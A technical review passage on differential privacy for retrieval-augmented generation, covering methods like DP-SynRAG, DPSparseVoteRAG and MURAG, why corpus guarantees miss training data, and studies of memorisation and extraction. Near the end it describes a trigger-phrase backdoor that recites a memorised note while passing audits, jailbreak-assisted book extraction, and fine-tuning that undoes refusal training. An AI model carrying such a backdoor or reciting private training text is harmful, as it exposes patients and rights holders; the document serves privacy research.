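Mori and colleagues also counted how often patients' full names appeared in answers. They asked 100 questions of the form "Who is the patient diagnosed with" a given disease. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary RAG leaked 81 names and DP-SynRAG leaked one. On 1,000 ordinary medical questions, the leaks fell from 22 to 2.4 on average. Some of the remaining leaks may be coincidences, since the model makes up names for its synthetic patients.

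This protection is stronger than the theorem guarantees at ε = 10. The experiment used only one simple attack, but the result makes sense given how little a single document can affect each token.

### Keywords in place of documents

DP-KSA, from Tang and colleagues, also adds its noise before the final prompt, but separately for each question. It relies on many factual questions having answers that are only a few words long. The algorithm fetches the 80 most relevant documents and generates one answer from each. It then counts how many answers contain each word, privately chooses the most common words, and puts them in the final prompt with the question but without the documents.

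Choosing each word with the exponential mechanism would use some of the privacy budget on every word. DP-KSA avoids this with propose-test-release. Suppose the algorithm is to release the top 20 words. Changing one document changes one answer, which can lower the count of the 20th word by one and raise the count of the 21st by one. If the gap between these counts is more than 2, the top 20 are the same set on every neighbouring corpus, so releasing them exactly reveals nothing about any one document. The gap depends on the documents, so the algorithm adds noise to it and subtracts a safety margin before checking that it is more than 2. This keeps the chance of wrongly passing the test within δ. The algorithm also uses some of the budget to privately choose how many words to release, favouring a number with a large gap after it.

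If the test fails, the algorithm releases no keywords, and the generator answers the question from its weights alone. At ε = 1 the test fails so frequently that DP-KSA is often no better than using no retrieval. The gains at larger ε are small. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 21.7 without retrieval, 22.6 at ε = 2 and 25.2 at ε = 8. Each of these ε values covers one answer, and a second question uses the same amount again.

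### Voting on each token

Koga and colleagues add the randomness while generating the answer. Their simpler algorithm, DPVoteRAG, randomly divides the retrieved documents among voters. Each voter is a run of the generator given the question, its own documents and the answer so far. The voters each produce a next token, and the algorithm chooses one by a noisy vote, adds it to the shared answer and repeats the process.

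One document can change only one vote. Removing Anna's note from the corpus lets the next-best document into the retrieved set and shifts the ranking of others. But the set differs by only one document, and the ranking doesn't matter because the documents are dealt out at random.

Every token uses up part of the privacy budget. With a total ε of 10 and 2 per token, the answer ends after five tokens. In an example from Koga and colleagues, DPVoteRAG was asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is and ran out of budget after "The Great Gatsby is a".

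The first few words of that answer didn't need any documents. DPSparseVoteRAG uses the sparse vector technique to avoid paying for such words. With 50 voters holding one document each, ε = 10 in total and 2 per paid token, it works as follows:

1. Run the generator once with no documents and note its next token.
2. Let the 50 voters produce their next tokens, and count how many match the token from the run without documents.
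3. Add Laplace noise of scale 4 to the count and compare it with a threshold of 25, which has its own Laplace noise of scale 2.
4. If the noisy count is above the threshold, append the token from the run without documents, and charge nothing.
5. Otherwise hold a noisy vote among the voters' tokens, append the winner, and charge ε = 2, half for the comparison and half for the vote. Then draw fresh noise for the threshold.
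6. Stop at the end of the answer or after five paid tokens.

The comparisons leading up to each token chosen by vote use ε = 1 in total, however many tokens are taken from the run without documents before it. The noise in the comparisons is small enough that, if 45 of the 50 voters agree with the run without documents, the algorithm holds an unnecessary vote less than 1% of the time. The vote in the fifth step adds noise only to the most popular tokens, not to the whole vocabulary of about 50,000. Which tokens are popular depends on the documents, so this shortcut needs a nonzero δ.

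DPSparseVoteRAG uses its privacy budget only on words like "novel", so its answers can be much longer. On 100 trivia questions with OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, DPSparseVoteRAG answered 57% correctly at ε = 10 and DPVoteRAG 49%, each with its best settings. Across models and question sets, DPSparseVoteRAG mostly beat the generator without retrieval at ε = 10 and above. Koga and colleagues chose only questions with at least 20 relevant Wikipedia passages, so the results give little evidence about questions that few documents can answer.

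They also ran a membership inference attack against a corpus of doctor-patient conversations. The attack worked well without differential privacy, but at ε = 10 it did no better than random guessing.

*RAG with Differential Privacy* (Grislain, 2024) describes another algorithm of this type, DP-RAG. It combines squeezed token scores instead of votes, much as DP-SynRAG does, and mixes in the scores from a run with only public text, so that the answer leans towards what the model would write without private documents. To handle the ranking problem, it privately chooses a similarity threshold that about k documents exceed, instead of taking the top k. Once the threshold is set, whether a document passes it doesn't depend on the others.

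Grislain offers a second version of this step that adapts the number of documents to the question. I'm less sure about this version because it weights each document by where its score falls between the highest and lowest scores, so one new document with a very high score can change all the weights. Grislain's argument that one document moves the first version's utility by at most 1 doesn't apply to the second as it stands.

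With around 5,000 documents and ε ≈ 5, DP-RAG needed about 100 documents containing the same fact to reach reasonable accuracy. Mori and colleagues later ran it on Medical Synth with ε = 10 for each of 1,000 questions, a total ε of about 10,000. It scored 49 to 67%, no better than DP-SynRAG with a total ε of 10. When they gave DP-RAG a total ε of 20 across 20 questions, it failed completely.

### Charging only the documents that a question uses

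Privacy loss from each question is less of a problem if different questions use different documents. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives every document its own privacy budget. Its algorithm, MURAG, sets a relevance threshold in advance, and each question uses the budgets of only the documents above it. A document that has used up its budget is excluded from all later searches. The total ε is then the most that any one document can use, however many questions users ask.

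The accounting is valid because whether a document's score passes a fixed threshold depends only on that document. If the algorithm took the top 50 documents instead, one document could push another out, and the two budgets would no longer be separate.

With each document usable for only one question, MURAG answered 100 independent questions at a total ε of 10 and was mostly more accurate than the generator without retrieval. Running DPSparseVoteRAG separately on each question needed a total ε above 1,000 for similar accuracy. Wikipedia suits MURAG because the 100 questions mostly drew on different passages, so the one-question limit rarely mattered.

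MURAG does worse on related questions. On a set of 400 questions in linked chains, only 18% of the documents it retrieved were among the 50 most relevant. A variant, MURAG-ADA, raised this to 41% by using a little of the privacy budget to set a private threshold for each question, so that fewer documents use up budget on questions they don't help to answer. In the extreme case, a user who asks the same question twice gets a good answer and then a bad one. Wu and colleagues suggest reusing earlier answers as documents, which uses no extra budget because the answers are already private. But I think a determined user could still use up the budgets of all the documents in a corpus by asking about everything in it.

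Wu and colleagues also tried a stronger membership attack, which asks 30 questions about the same document. Its AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.5. This must be partly because a document whose privacy budget covers only one question is unavailable for the other 29.

### Releasing counts

A one-time release can also be a table of counts. In *Differentially Private Datastore Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Inference*, Abouelenein and Torki (2026) build a reusable store for classification tasks such as sorting news articles by topic. They divide the embedding space into buckets using random planes, so that similar texts usually land in the same bucket, and count the training examples of each class in each bucket. They do this four times with different planes. One example changes four counts by 1 each, so adding Laplace noise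 of scale 4/ε to every count makes the whole release purely ε-differentially private.

The store has to add noise to the empty buckets too. If it left them out, an attacker would know for certain that a missing bucket held no examples.

To classify a new text, the system finds its bucket in each of the four tables and adds up the noisy counts. At ε = 5, accuracy fell by an average of 2.6 percentage points across seven datasets. A membership attack was right 70% of the time without privacy, 57% at ε = 5 and 54% at ε = 3, compared with 50% for guessing. The abstract gives the accuracy at ε = 5 but the attack result at ε = 3, which makes the trade-off look slightly better than it is. The store holds only class counts, so it can't supply the facts for a written answer.

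### Private search with the original text

Some guarantees cover the search but not the answer. *ScoreShield* (2026) makes the similarity scores and the identities of the returned chunks private. Its experiments use Wikipedia, so returning the text of the chunks does no harm. The paper states that protecting answers about a sensitive corpus would require further mechanisms.

Arzanipour and colleagues define a retriever that is differentially private with respect to changes in one document, and conclude by post-processing that the generator can't leak more than the retriever does. This is correct if the generator sees only the retriever's private output. But if that output is a list of chunk numbers and the system then loads those chunks into the prompt, it has read the private data again, and post-processing no longer applies. If the retriever outputs the chunks verbatim, its ε and δ can't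 both be small, because it could return Anna's note only when the corpus contained it.

### Changing the words

A different approach leaves the documents separate and randomises the words in them. Under local differential privacy, a mechanism replaces each word at random, such that for any two words w and w′ and any replacement z,

Pr[z | w] ≤ e^ε · Pr[z | w′].

When a word is replaced at random, seeing the replacement tells an attacker little about the original. The noise has to be heavy because each word is randomised separately, so other documents can't help mask it. Suppose a hospital has a list of 1,000 diagnoses and wants to randomise the one in each note. The best simple scheme keeps the true diagnosis with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 999) and otherwise picks one of the others at random. At ε = 5, 87% of the notes end up with the wrong disease. At ε = 10, only 4% do, but the privacy guarantee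 is very weak.

The guarantee also applies to each word separately. If Anna has 20 notes and each names her diagnosis, the scheme at ε = 5 leaves "hepatitis C" in 2.6 of them on average, while any particular wrong diagnosis appears in about 0.02. An attacker who reads all 20 notes can usually identify her diagnosis by picking the one that repeats. The theorem does not rule this out, because the budgets for the 20 words add up to ε = 100.

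Metric differential privacy relaxes the bound to e^(ε·d(w, w′)), where d is the distance between the two words, usually between their embeddings. Similar words become hard to tell apart, so the replacement can stay close in meaning, but distant words may remain easy to distinguish. An ε from this definition can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the distances.

LPRAG, described in *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (2025), applies local differential privacy only to sensitive items it detects in the text, such as names, ages and medical terms. It divides the privacy budget among them according to their importance to the meaning. Perturbing only these items preserves more of the text, but words the detector doesn't flag get no protection. For example, a note about "the singer who cancelled her tour in March"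 might contain no detectable name. *Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the random replacements for sensitive items can also be imprecise or false, which is a problem in a system meant to supply facts.

Redaction and paraphrasing have no guarantee of this kind, even per word. Grislain points out that masking depends on someone's judgement about what could identify a person in combination with other public data, and that it is very easy to get wrong. Having a language model rewrite each document without the sensitive parts is more flexible, but Wu and colleagues note that such methods remain vulnerable to strong attacks. These methods may still be worth using, but an operator can't state an ε for them. Bodea and colleagues found that few papers on RAG privacy state which kind of leakage they protect against, so readers often can't tell from the label "privacy-preserving"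 what a method prevents.

### What the theorems take for granted about the generator

In the theorems about whole documents, the protected dataset is the corpus, or the labelled examples in the case of the datastore. None of the theorems treats the generator's training set as protected, and the papers address it only in their assumptions, if at all.

Under Koga and colleagues' assumption that the training data and the corpus are disjoint, even an attacker with the model's weights and training data learns nothing about the corpus from them. Their main experiments don't fit this assumption well, as they acknowledge, because the corpus is Wikipedia, which most language models are trained on. The overlap doesn't harm anyone's privacy, but a model that can answer the questions without the corpus is a poor test of retrieval. Grislain avoids this problem by using invented diseases, as do Mori and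 colleagues.

Tang and colleagues treat all the training data as public, and leave for future work how DP-KSA affects leakage of training data from a generator trained on private text.

| Method | Where the noise enters | Dataset protected, and unit | Stated assumption about the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SynRAG | Before the prompt, once, in writing a synthetic corpus | Corpus, one document | None |
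| DP-KSA | Before the final prompt, in choosing keywords for each question | Corpus, one document | Its training data are public |
| DPVoteRAG and DPSparseVoteRAG | In the answer, through noisy votes on tokens | Corpus, one document per person | A public model, trained on data disjoint from the corpus |
| DP-RAG | In the choice of documents and in the answer, through random sampling from combined token scores | Corpus, one document per person | None, but the test documents are invented so that the model can't know them |
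| MURAG and MURAG-ADA | In the answer, with a separate budget for each document; MURAG-ADA also adds noise to the relevance threshold | Corpus, one document | A public model, independent of the corpus |
| Private datastore | Before any question, in the class counts | Labelled examples, one example | None |

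## Does the guarantee reach the weights? The argument premise by premise

A hospital that adopts DP-SynRAG or a similar method gets a theorem about its notes. From there it is easy to slide into a broader conclusion about the whole system:

1. The sanitiser's output is differentially private.
2. The generator reads only that output.
3. Computing on a differentially private output costs no further privacy.
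4. Therefore the answer is private.

Arzanipour and colleagues' post-processing argument is only about the corpus, but their notation makes it easy to read the argument as covering the weights too. They write the answer as G(q′), where q′ is the query joined to the retrieved documents, and this expression has no symbol for the weights. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the token probabilities depend on θ, give the training text its own symbol, and warn in the introduction that models can expose memorised training data.

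In the fuller notation, the answer is y = G(θ, q, S(C)). The claim that the generator reads only sanitised text is false, because the generator also uses θ and q, and S alters neither. The claim about computing on private outputs is true provided the computation is the same function for both neighbouring datasets. The conclusion is incomplete because "private" has no meaning until we say which dataset is protected.

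*From One Query to Many* writes any guarantee for private retrieval as a single inequality in which three things must be specified: which datasets count as neighbours, how ε and δ grow with the number of queries, and what the attacker observes. Private retrieval methods define neighbours as pairs of corpora, but a guarantee about memorised text would have to define them as pairs of training sets.

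### Two corpora, one set of weights

The argument holds for the corpus. For any fixed weights θ, if S is (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to C, then so is the answer.

To prove it, fix a query q as well and define f(s) = G(θ, q, s). Adding Anna Verhulst's note to the corpus, or removing it, changes neither θ nor q, so f is the same function for the neighbouring corpora C and C′. Post-processing then gives, for every set O of answers,

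Pr[G(θ, q, S(C)) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[G(θ, q, S(C′)) ∈ O] + δ.

The guarantee holds for every θ, so it holds even if the attacker has a copy of the weights. It still holds after averaging over the randomness in training, provided that changing C doesn't change how the model was trained. Methods that add noise while the system composes the answer, such as those of Koga and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, don't fit the form G(θ, q, S(C)), but their theorems have the same structure.

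The size of the guarantee needs some care. Arzanipour and colleagues conclude that an attacker trying to tell whether a document is in the corpus will say "yes" about equally often whether it is there or not, with a gap of at most δ. That follows only if ε = 0. The correct limit on the gap, which *From One Query to Many* derives from the two-error form of the definition, is

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

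At ε = 1 and δ = 0 this is 0.46, so an attacker could say "yes" for 73% of the documents that are in the corpus and 27% of those that aren't.

If the model can recite Anna's note from its training set, the theorem still holds but gives her little protection, because the model was trained on the note in both of the worlds the theorem compares.

### Two training sets, one corpus

If the corpus is fixed and T and T′ are training sets with and without the note, the function that turns sanitised text into an answer is G(A(T), q, ·) for T and G(A(T′), q, ·) for T′. These are different functions, so the proof above fails at its first step. The following result shows that no other proof can succeed in general.

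For any fixed corpus, query and sanitiser, the answer is (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to T for every possible generator if and only if the training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private.

One direction again follows from post-processing. The system computes the answer from A's output without accessing T again, so if A is private, the same guarantee holds for the answer.

For the other direction, suppose A is not (ε, δ)-differentially private. Then there are neighbouring training sets T and T′ and a set W of possible weights with

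Pr[A(T) ∈ W] > e^ε · Pr[A(T′) ∈ W] + δ.

A generator could write "yes" if its weights are in W and "no" otherwise, whatever the query and the documents. The probability of "yes" would then equal the probability that the weights are in W, so the answer would violate the definition by the same margin as the weights do.

The proof uses no property of S. Even if the sanitiser returned a blank page for every query, which reveals nothing about the corpus, the answer would still reveal whether the weights are in W.

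The generator in the proof is artificial, and a real one may reveal much less than its weights contain. An operator could also protect T without private training by adding noise to the model's outputs. But an attacker with a copy of θ can compute directly from the file whether the weights are in W, whatever the generator outputs. Ordinary training is partly random, because the developer starts from random weights and shuffles the text, but that randomness isn't chosen to hide a record and has no proven ε.

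*Congenial Differential Privacy under Mandated Disclosure* (2020) discusses data curators who adjust their noisy statistics to agree with facts that they must publish exactly. Like the clerk who corrects a noisy count from the records, they need the confidential data to do this, so the post-processing theorem doesn't apply in general. A generator is similar because its weights hold information that an ordinary analyst lacks. But the curator goes back to the data that the release was supposed to protect, while the generator draws on training data that the sanitiser's guarantee never covered.

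### A memorised note in numbers

Suppose Anna's note was in the training set. When an attacker types its opening words, the model writes out the rest with probability 0.3. If the note had not been in T, the model would have produced the same text with probability 10⁻⁹, roughly the chance of calling 30 coin flips correctly. Suppose also that the retrieved documents make no difference, so that

G(θ, q, s) = G(θ, q) for every s.

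Let O be the set of answers that contain the note. The definition of differential privacy with respect to T then requires

0.3 ≤ e^ε · 10⁻⁹ + δ.

With δ = 0, ε must be at least ln(3 × 10⁸) ≈ 19.5. At ε = 1, δ must be about 0.3, which gives a guarantee no better than that of a mechanism that publishes the note outright three times in ten. Raising ε to 10 lowers the required δ only to 0.29998. If the 0.3 comes from random token sampling rather than from randomness in training, an attacker who tries ten times gets the note at least once with probability 97%, and the required δ at ε = 1 rises to 0.97.

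This calculation doesn't involve the sanitiser's ε. The system is perfectly private with respect to the corpus C, because its answers don't depend on C and so satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.

Tang and colleagues compare DP-KSA with the same model answering without any documents. They label that baseline ε = 0 and describe it as inherently private because it involves no retrieval. The label is correct for the corpus, but it puts the model, with all its memorised text, at the most private end of a chart with ε along the bottom. Reading that position as a measure of overall privacy is dangerous if the generator is a model like Lang1, trained on patient records.

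Khaderi and colleagues observed the same thing in real models, which produced memorised Enron contact details while searching a corpus that contained none of them.

### What a private training algorithm would add

Let the training algorithm be (ε_T, δ_T)-differentially private, with ε_T and δ_T unspecified for now. How to achieve useful values is a separate problem.

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, work out what such a guarantee does for extraction. Their attacker may send any number of prompts, choosing each after reading the earlier replies, and ends with a list of m guesses at the secret. Let κ be the probability that the best such list contains the secret when the attacker has everything except the trained model. With the model, the probability of success is at most

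e^(ε_T) · κ + δ_T.

When the secret is one of N equally likely candidates, one can construct a private mechanism for which the best attack exactly reaches the limit set by its guarantee. So the theorem can't be improved in general, and proving a smaller limit requires facts about the particular training algorithm.

Che and colleagues measure how hard the secret is to guess in bits of min-entropy, the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability of the single best guess. For δ_T = 0, extraction stays below a risk level τ of at most one half if the secret has at least

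ε_T · log₂(e) + log₂(m/τ)

bits. With ε_T = 8, one guess and a risk level of 1%, this comes to about 18 bits. A random ten-digit number has 33 bits and is safe by this rule, but an easily guessed diagnosis is not.

Repeating a text in the training set raises the requirement, because removing k copies means removing k records. If the ten-digit number appears three times, the rule requires 41 bits, so 33 are no longer enough.

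### The four cases

Let the sanitiser be (ε_S, δ_S)-differentially private with respect to the corpus, where ε_S and δ_S cover all the answers the attacker receives. For each place Anna's note might be, we compare the actual world with one in which the note does not appear anywhere.

If the note is only in the corpus, the training set is the same in both worlds, so the result for fixed weights applies and the bound is (ε_S, δ_S).

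If the note is only in the training set, the corpus is the same in both worlds. Everything the attacker receives is computed from θ and material unrelated to the note, so the bound is (ε_T, δ_T). This bound doesn't grow with the number of questions, because training released the weights once and each answer reuses them. ε_S does grow under a method like DP-KSA, where each answer adds to the privacy loss.

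If the note is in neither place, the two worlds are identical and no guarantee is needed. The attacker succeeds with probability κ.

If the note is in both places, remove it in two steps. Write T′ and C′ for the training set and corpus without it. Taking the note out of the training set gives

Pr[y ∈ O | T, C] ≤ e^(ε_T) · Pr[y ∈ O | T′, C] + δ_T,

and taking it out of the corpus as well gives

Pr[y ∈ O | T, C] ≤ e^(ε_T + ε_S) · Pr[y ∈ O | T′, C′] + e^(ε_T) · δ_S + δ_T.

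So the values of ε add. The basic composition theorem gives the same ε with a smaller δ, equal to δ_T + δ_S. The sanitised documents can raise the attacker's chance of guessing correctly from κ to e^(ε_S)·κ, and the weights can then multiply that chance by e^(ε_T).

The table uses δ_T = δ_S = 0, ε_S = 1 and a text that an attacker without the system would have a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing. Deployed systems usually use ordinary training, which corresponds to ε_T = ∞.

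| Where the note is | Bound on ε | Chance of extracting it, ordinary training | Chance of extracting it, ε_T = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus only | ε_S | At most 2.7 in a billion | At most 2.7 in a billion |
| Training set only | ε_T | No limit | At most 3.0 in a million |
| Both | ε_T + ε_S | No limit | At most 8.1 in a million |
| Neither | None needed | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A hospital that downloads a model and connects it to a sanitised corpus therefore gets the sanitiser's privacy guarantee only for notes that were never in the model's training set. Lowering ε_S from 1 to 0.1 strengthens the guarantee for those notes only.

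The sum ε_T + ε_S for a note in both T and C depends partly on composition holding across different databases. Composition usually describes repeated queries to one database, but T and C are separate databases with different owners. The standard proof assumes that the target's record is either in every database or in none, although a patient may be in some and not in others. In *On the Choice of Databases in Differential Privacy Composition*, Hartmann, Bindschaedler and West (2022) let membership vary between databases and show that the standard composition theorems still hold in the worst case. As a result, ε_T + ε_S also limits how well an attacker can tell whether the note is only in the training set or only in the corpus.

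The sanitiser's guarantee must also hold for any weights, because the sanitiser may itself use a language model. In the method of Mori and colleagues, a model writes the synthetic corpus, and text memorised from its own training data can pass into the synthetic documents without increasing ε_S. If the generator also writes the corpus, ε_T already covers this. If a separate model writes it and the developers trained both models on Anna's note, the second model's weights are another release from the training data, with their own ε to add.

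Finally, ε_T and ε_S must apply to the same unit of data. If training protects a sequence of tokens while the sanitiser protects a document, and Anna's note fills three sequences, the weights contribute 3ε_T. The definitions of neighbouring datasets must match too. Converting from adding or removing a record to replacing one doubles ε and, according to *From One Query to Many*, multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε. For DP-SynRAG's published setting of ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻³, the converted δ is 22. A probability can't exceed 1, so that guarantee is empty, and the combined guarantee is empty too, whatever ε_T is.

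### Does keeping the two datasets apart help?

If the training data and the corpus are disjoint, as Koga and colleagues assume, parallel composition applies and only the largest ε counts, so the system's privacy loss may seem to come only from its sanitiser.

However, the largest ε is taken over all the mechanisms, including the training algorithm. *Making the Most of Parallel Composition in Differential Privacy* (Smith, Asghar and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of the parallel composition theorem that matches RAG closely. A mechanism M₁ reads one part of the data and releases an output y₁. A second mechanism M₂ reads the other part together with y₁. In RAG, M₁ is training, y₁ is the weights, and M₂ is a sanitiser that may use the weights.

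The proof considers where the changed record lies. If it is in the part that M₂ reads, y₁ has the same distribution in both worlds, and only M₂'s guarantee matters. If it is in the part that M₁ reads, M₂ has the same data in both worlds, and only M₁'s guarantee matters. The attacker may be after a record in either part, so the ε for the pair is the larger of the two. With ε_S = 1 and ε_T = ∞, that is ∞.

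Disjoint data does rule out the note being in both places, so with private training the combined privacy loss would be bounded by max(ε_T, ε_S) instead of the sum. Hartmann and colleagues use a similar saving for hospital statistics. A patient can spend the night in at most 365 hospitals in a year, so at most 365 releases compose for any one person, even if the country has more hospitals. Such a limit reduces the number of terms in the sum but can't make an infinite term finite.

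Smith and colleagues' theorem also requires a rule that assigns each record to a part by its content. A hospital could train on notes dated before 2024 and search only the later ones. This works if the unit of privacy is the note. If the unit is the person, the two values of ε add again, because Anna may have a note from 2019 in the training set and one from 2025 in the corpus, both naming hepatitis C.

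### Does a sanitised prompt give the attacker less to work with?

Sanitising leaves less private text in the prompt, and so fewer cues to set off the model's memory, but it doesn't change the query, which the attacker writes. Anyone who knows the opening words of Anna's note can type them. An attacker with the weights can leave out the retrieval system altogether.

The right cue may not resemble the note. Che and colleagues construct a model that gives exactly the same predictions along the note's text as a model that never saw it, but recites the whole note after a single prompt containing a reserved trigger phrase. No test that scores the model on the note's text can detect this. They reproduced the result with a billion-parameter model that passed the audits practitioners use. The construction requires control of the training run, so it doesn't describe normal memorisation, but it shows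 that a clean corpus doesn't prevent extraction when the query can contain the trigger.

The guarantee for the corpus also limits how much any one document can reduce the chance that the system recites the memorised note. Suppose that with some corpus this probability is 0.3, and that S has ε = 1 and δ = 0. The definition applies in both directions, so after any one document is added or removed the probability must still be at least 0.3/e ≈ 0.11. This holds even if the added document would otherwise have steered the model away from the note.

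Stronger privacy for the corpus can also mean more reliance on the weights. DP-KSA falls back on the bare model more often as ε gets smaller, so tightening ε from 8 to 1 produces more answers from the weights alone. The theorems do not settle whether these answers contain more memorised text than answers with retrieved documents. Answering that would take experiments.

### The tokens that cost nothing

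The problem also affects DPSparseVoteRAG, which spends privacy budget only on the tokens that need the corpus. It takes the other tokens from the output of a run without documents, which Koga and colleagues call the non-private output. Spending no budget on these tokens is correct for C, because that run never reads the corpus. But the algorithm copies them directly from a model that has no protection for T.

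Suppose there are 50 voters, the threshold is 25, and the model has memorised Anna's note so firmly that it will continue the note whatever document is in the prompt. The attacker types the opening words. The run without documents proposes the next word of the note, and so do all 50 voters. The noisy count then falls below the noisy threshold only about once in 800 tokens. When it does, the algorithm holds a vote, and all 50 voters choose the memorised word. Otherwise the algorithm appends the word without using any of the privacy budget. The attacker can therefore extract the whole note with the budget nearly untouched, even though the theorem about the corpus still holds.

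DPVoteRAG's limit of about five tokens would cut the recitation short, but only as a side effect, and the attacker could continue it by pasting those words into the next query. The sparse version removes that limit.

The voting itself doesn't hide the training set either. The noise hides a change in one vote, but all 50 voters are copies of one model, so removing Anna's note from the training set could change all 50 votes. Applying group privacy to DPVoteRAG at a total ε of 10 would give ε = 500 and a δ far above 1. Voting could hide her note in the training set only if the voters had trained on separate parts of T, so that the note could affect just one of them.

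## What language models memorise and how much can be extracted

The missing guarantee for the training set matters because trained models retain some sensitive data from it. Researchers measure how much in several ways, and a model can look safe by one measure but not by another.

### Three measures

Exposure applies to planted secrets. Before training, the tester adds a made-up line to the training text, say a patient's name followed by nine random digits. After training, the tester ranks all N possible codes by the probability the model gives them and finds the rank r of the real one. Then

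exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r.

In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed a test of memorisation that plants a random secret, such as a nine-digit code, in the training data. The test then ranks all billion possible codes by the probability the trained model assigns them. If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is about 30 bits, the highest possible. If it ranks halfway down the list, about where chance would put it, its exposure is 1 bit. Because the digits are random, nothing in the context helps a model guess them, so a very high rank almost certainly comes from training. The test covers only planted secrets, so it can be used to compare training methods but not to find out what a finished model has memorised about real patients.

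In prefix extraction, the tester takes a passage of training text, typically 100 tokens long, and prompts the model with the beginning, often the first 50 tokens. The model continues by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token. The passage counts as extracted if the continuation matches the rest exactly. When developers release a model, they often publish the percentage of tested passages that were extracted.

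Chatbots usually draw their tokens at random, though, so the same prompt can bring out a passage on one attempt and not on the next. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore work with p_z, the probability that one attempt produces the whole remainder of passage z. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

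1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ,

so to reach a chance of p the attacker needs

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − p_z).

Estimating p_z takes one run of the model, because p_z is the product of the probabilities of the correct tokens, each given the text before it.

One of their examples uses Pythia 12B, from a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The model is given the first 50 tokens of a training passage. It ranks the correct token as most probable for each of the next 36 tokens, but ranks the 37th correct token second. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it departs from the passage at that point and the standard test records no extraction. If the model instead samples from its 40 most probable tokens, it sometimes picks the correct 37th token, and every remaining correct token is then the most probable one. Sampling this way reproduces the whole rest of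 the passage with probability 16.2%, which means about six attempts on average. The chance of extracting it at least once is slightly better than even after four attempts, at least 90% after 14 and at least 99% after 27.

### What raises the rate

In 2022 Carlini and colleagues found that prefix extraction increases with model size, the number of copies of the passage in the training text, and prefix length. Researchers later reported consistent results for Pythia.

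Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 Enron emails from the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 0.76% of them from a 1-billion-parameter model, 1.3% from a 2.8-billion one and 3.07% from a 12-billion one. With unlimited random attempts, the rate rises to 9.04% for the 2.8-billion model and 16.07% for the largest. These maximum rates include emails that would take an enormous number of attempts to extract, so they don't measure what an ordinary user would see. For an attacker who wants a 50% chance of success, random sampling from the 2.8-billion model beats greedy decoding only after 17 attempts. Limiting queries therefore gives some protection against chatbot users, but none against someone with a copy of the weights.

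They also found that phone numbers with more copies in the Pile were easier to extract. This puts a patient with many notes at greater risk. If Anna Verhulst's 20 notes all carry the same header and diagnosis, the training text contains 20 near-copies of that information, even though each note appears only once.

An attacker who knows only a few words of the text preceding a memorised contact detail may still recover part of it. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on contact details and shortened the prefix from 80 tokens to 10. The output still scored 0.34 on average, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 is an exact match.

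### Books

Books give the clearest evidence that models store long passages in their weights. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Like ordinary customers, they could only send prompts and read replies. They gave each model a short opening from a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter novel they recovered with the best settings they found for each model, counting only stretches of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word and in the right order. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's refusals.

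| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The low figure for GPT-4.1 doesn't show that it memorised less, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, and a refusal doesn't change what is stored in its weights.

These results are far from typical. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorised, and most of their runs still recovered 10% or less. They extracted nearly the whole text of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Famous novels, unlike most clinical notes, also exist in many copies online.

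Extraction is easier for an attacker who has the model's weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, a 2025 study, counts a passage as extracted when p_z passes a chosen threshold, so its measurements don't depend on which outputs happen to be sampled. According to Ahmed and colleagues, its main example is Llama 3.1 70B, a downloadable model from Meta. Given a short opening, the model reproduced the whole of the same Harry Potter novel almost word for word, using a decoding method that the commercial interfaces don't offer.

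Fine-tuning can also undo a model's training not to recite memorised text. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on an ordinary writing task. Given prompts that described the content without quoting it, the models then reproduced up to 85 to 90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, including verbatim passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce books by more than 30 unrelated authors, while fine-tuning on synthetic text led them to reproduce far less. The memorised text must therefore have been in the weights since pretraining. Similarly, a hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own notes could make it more likely to reproduce text that its developer had trained it to withhold.

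### Personal details and fine-tuning data

Evidence on contact details comes mostly from older open models, because testers can look up the training text only for those models. Subramani and colleagues took 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile. They gave the models up to 80 tokens of the text before each detail and counted a success only when greedy decoding produced the detail exactly. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced 13.6% of the details, and the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%. The larger model's rate was about 20% for email addresses, 14% for IP addresses and at most 5% for phone numbers.

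That test assumes an attacker who has the text just before the secret. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tests an attacker who knows far less. It sent GPT-J-6B, another open model, 5,000 identical prompts that contained nobody's name. Over three runs, the replies contained an average of 374 different email addresses that appear in the Enron emails the model had trained on.

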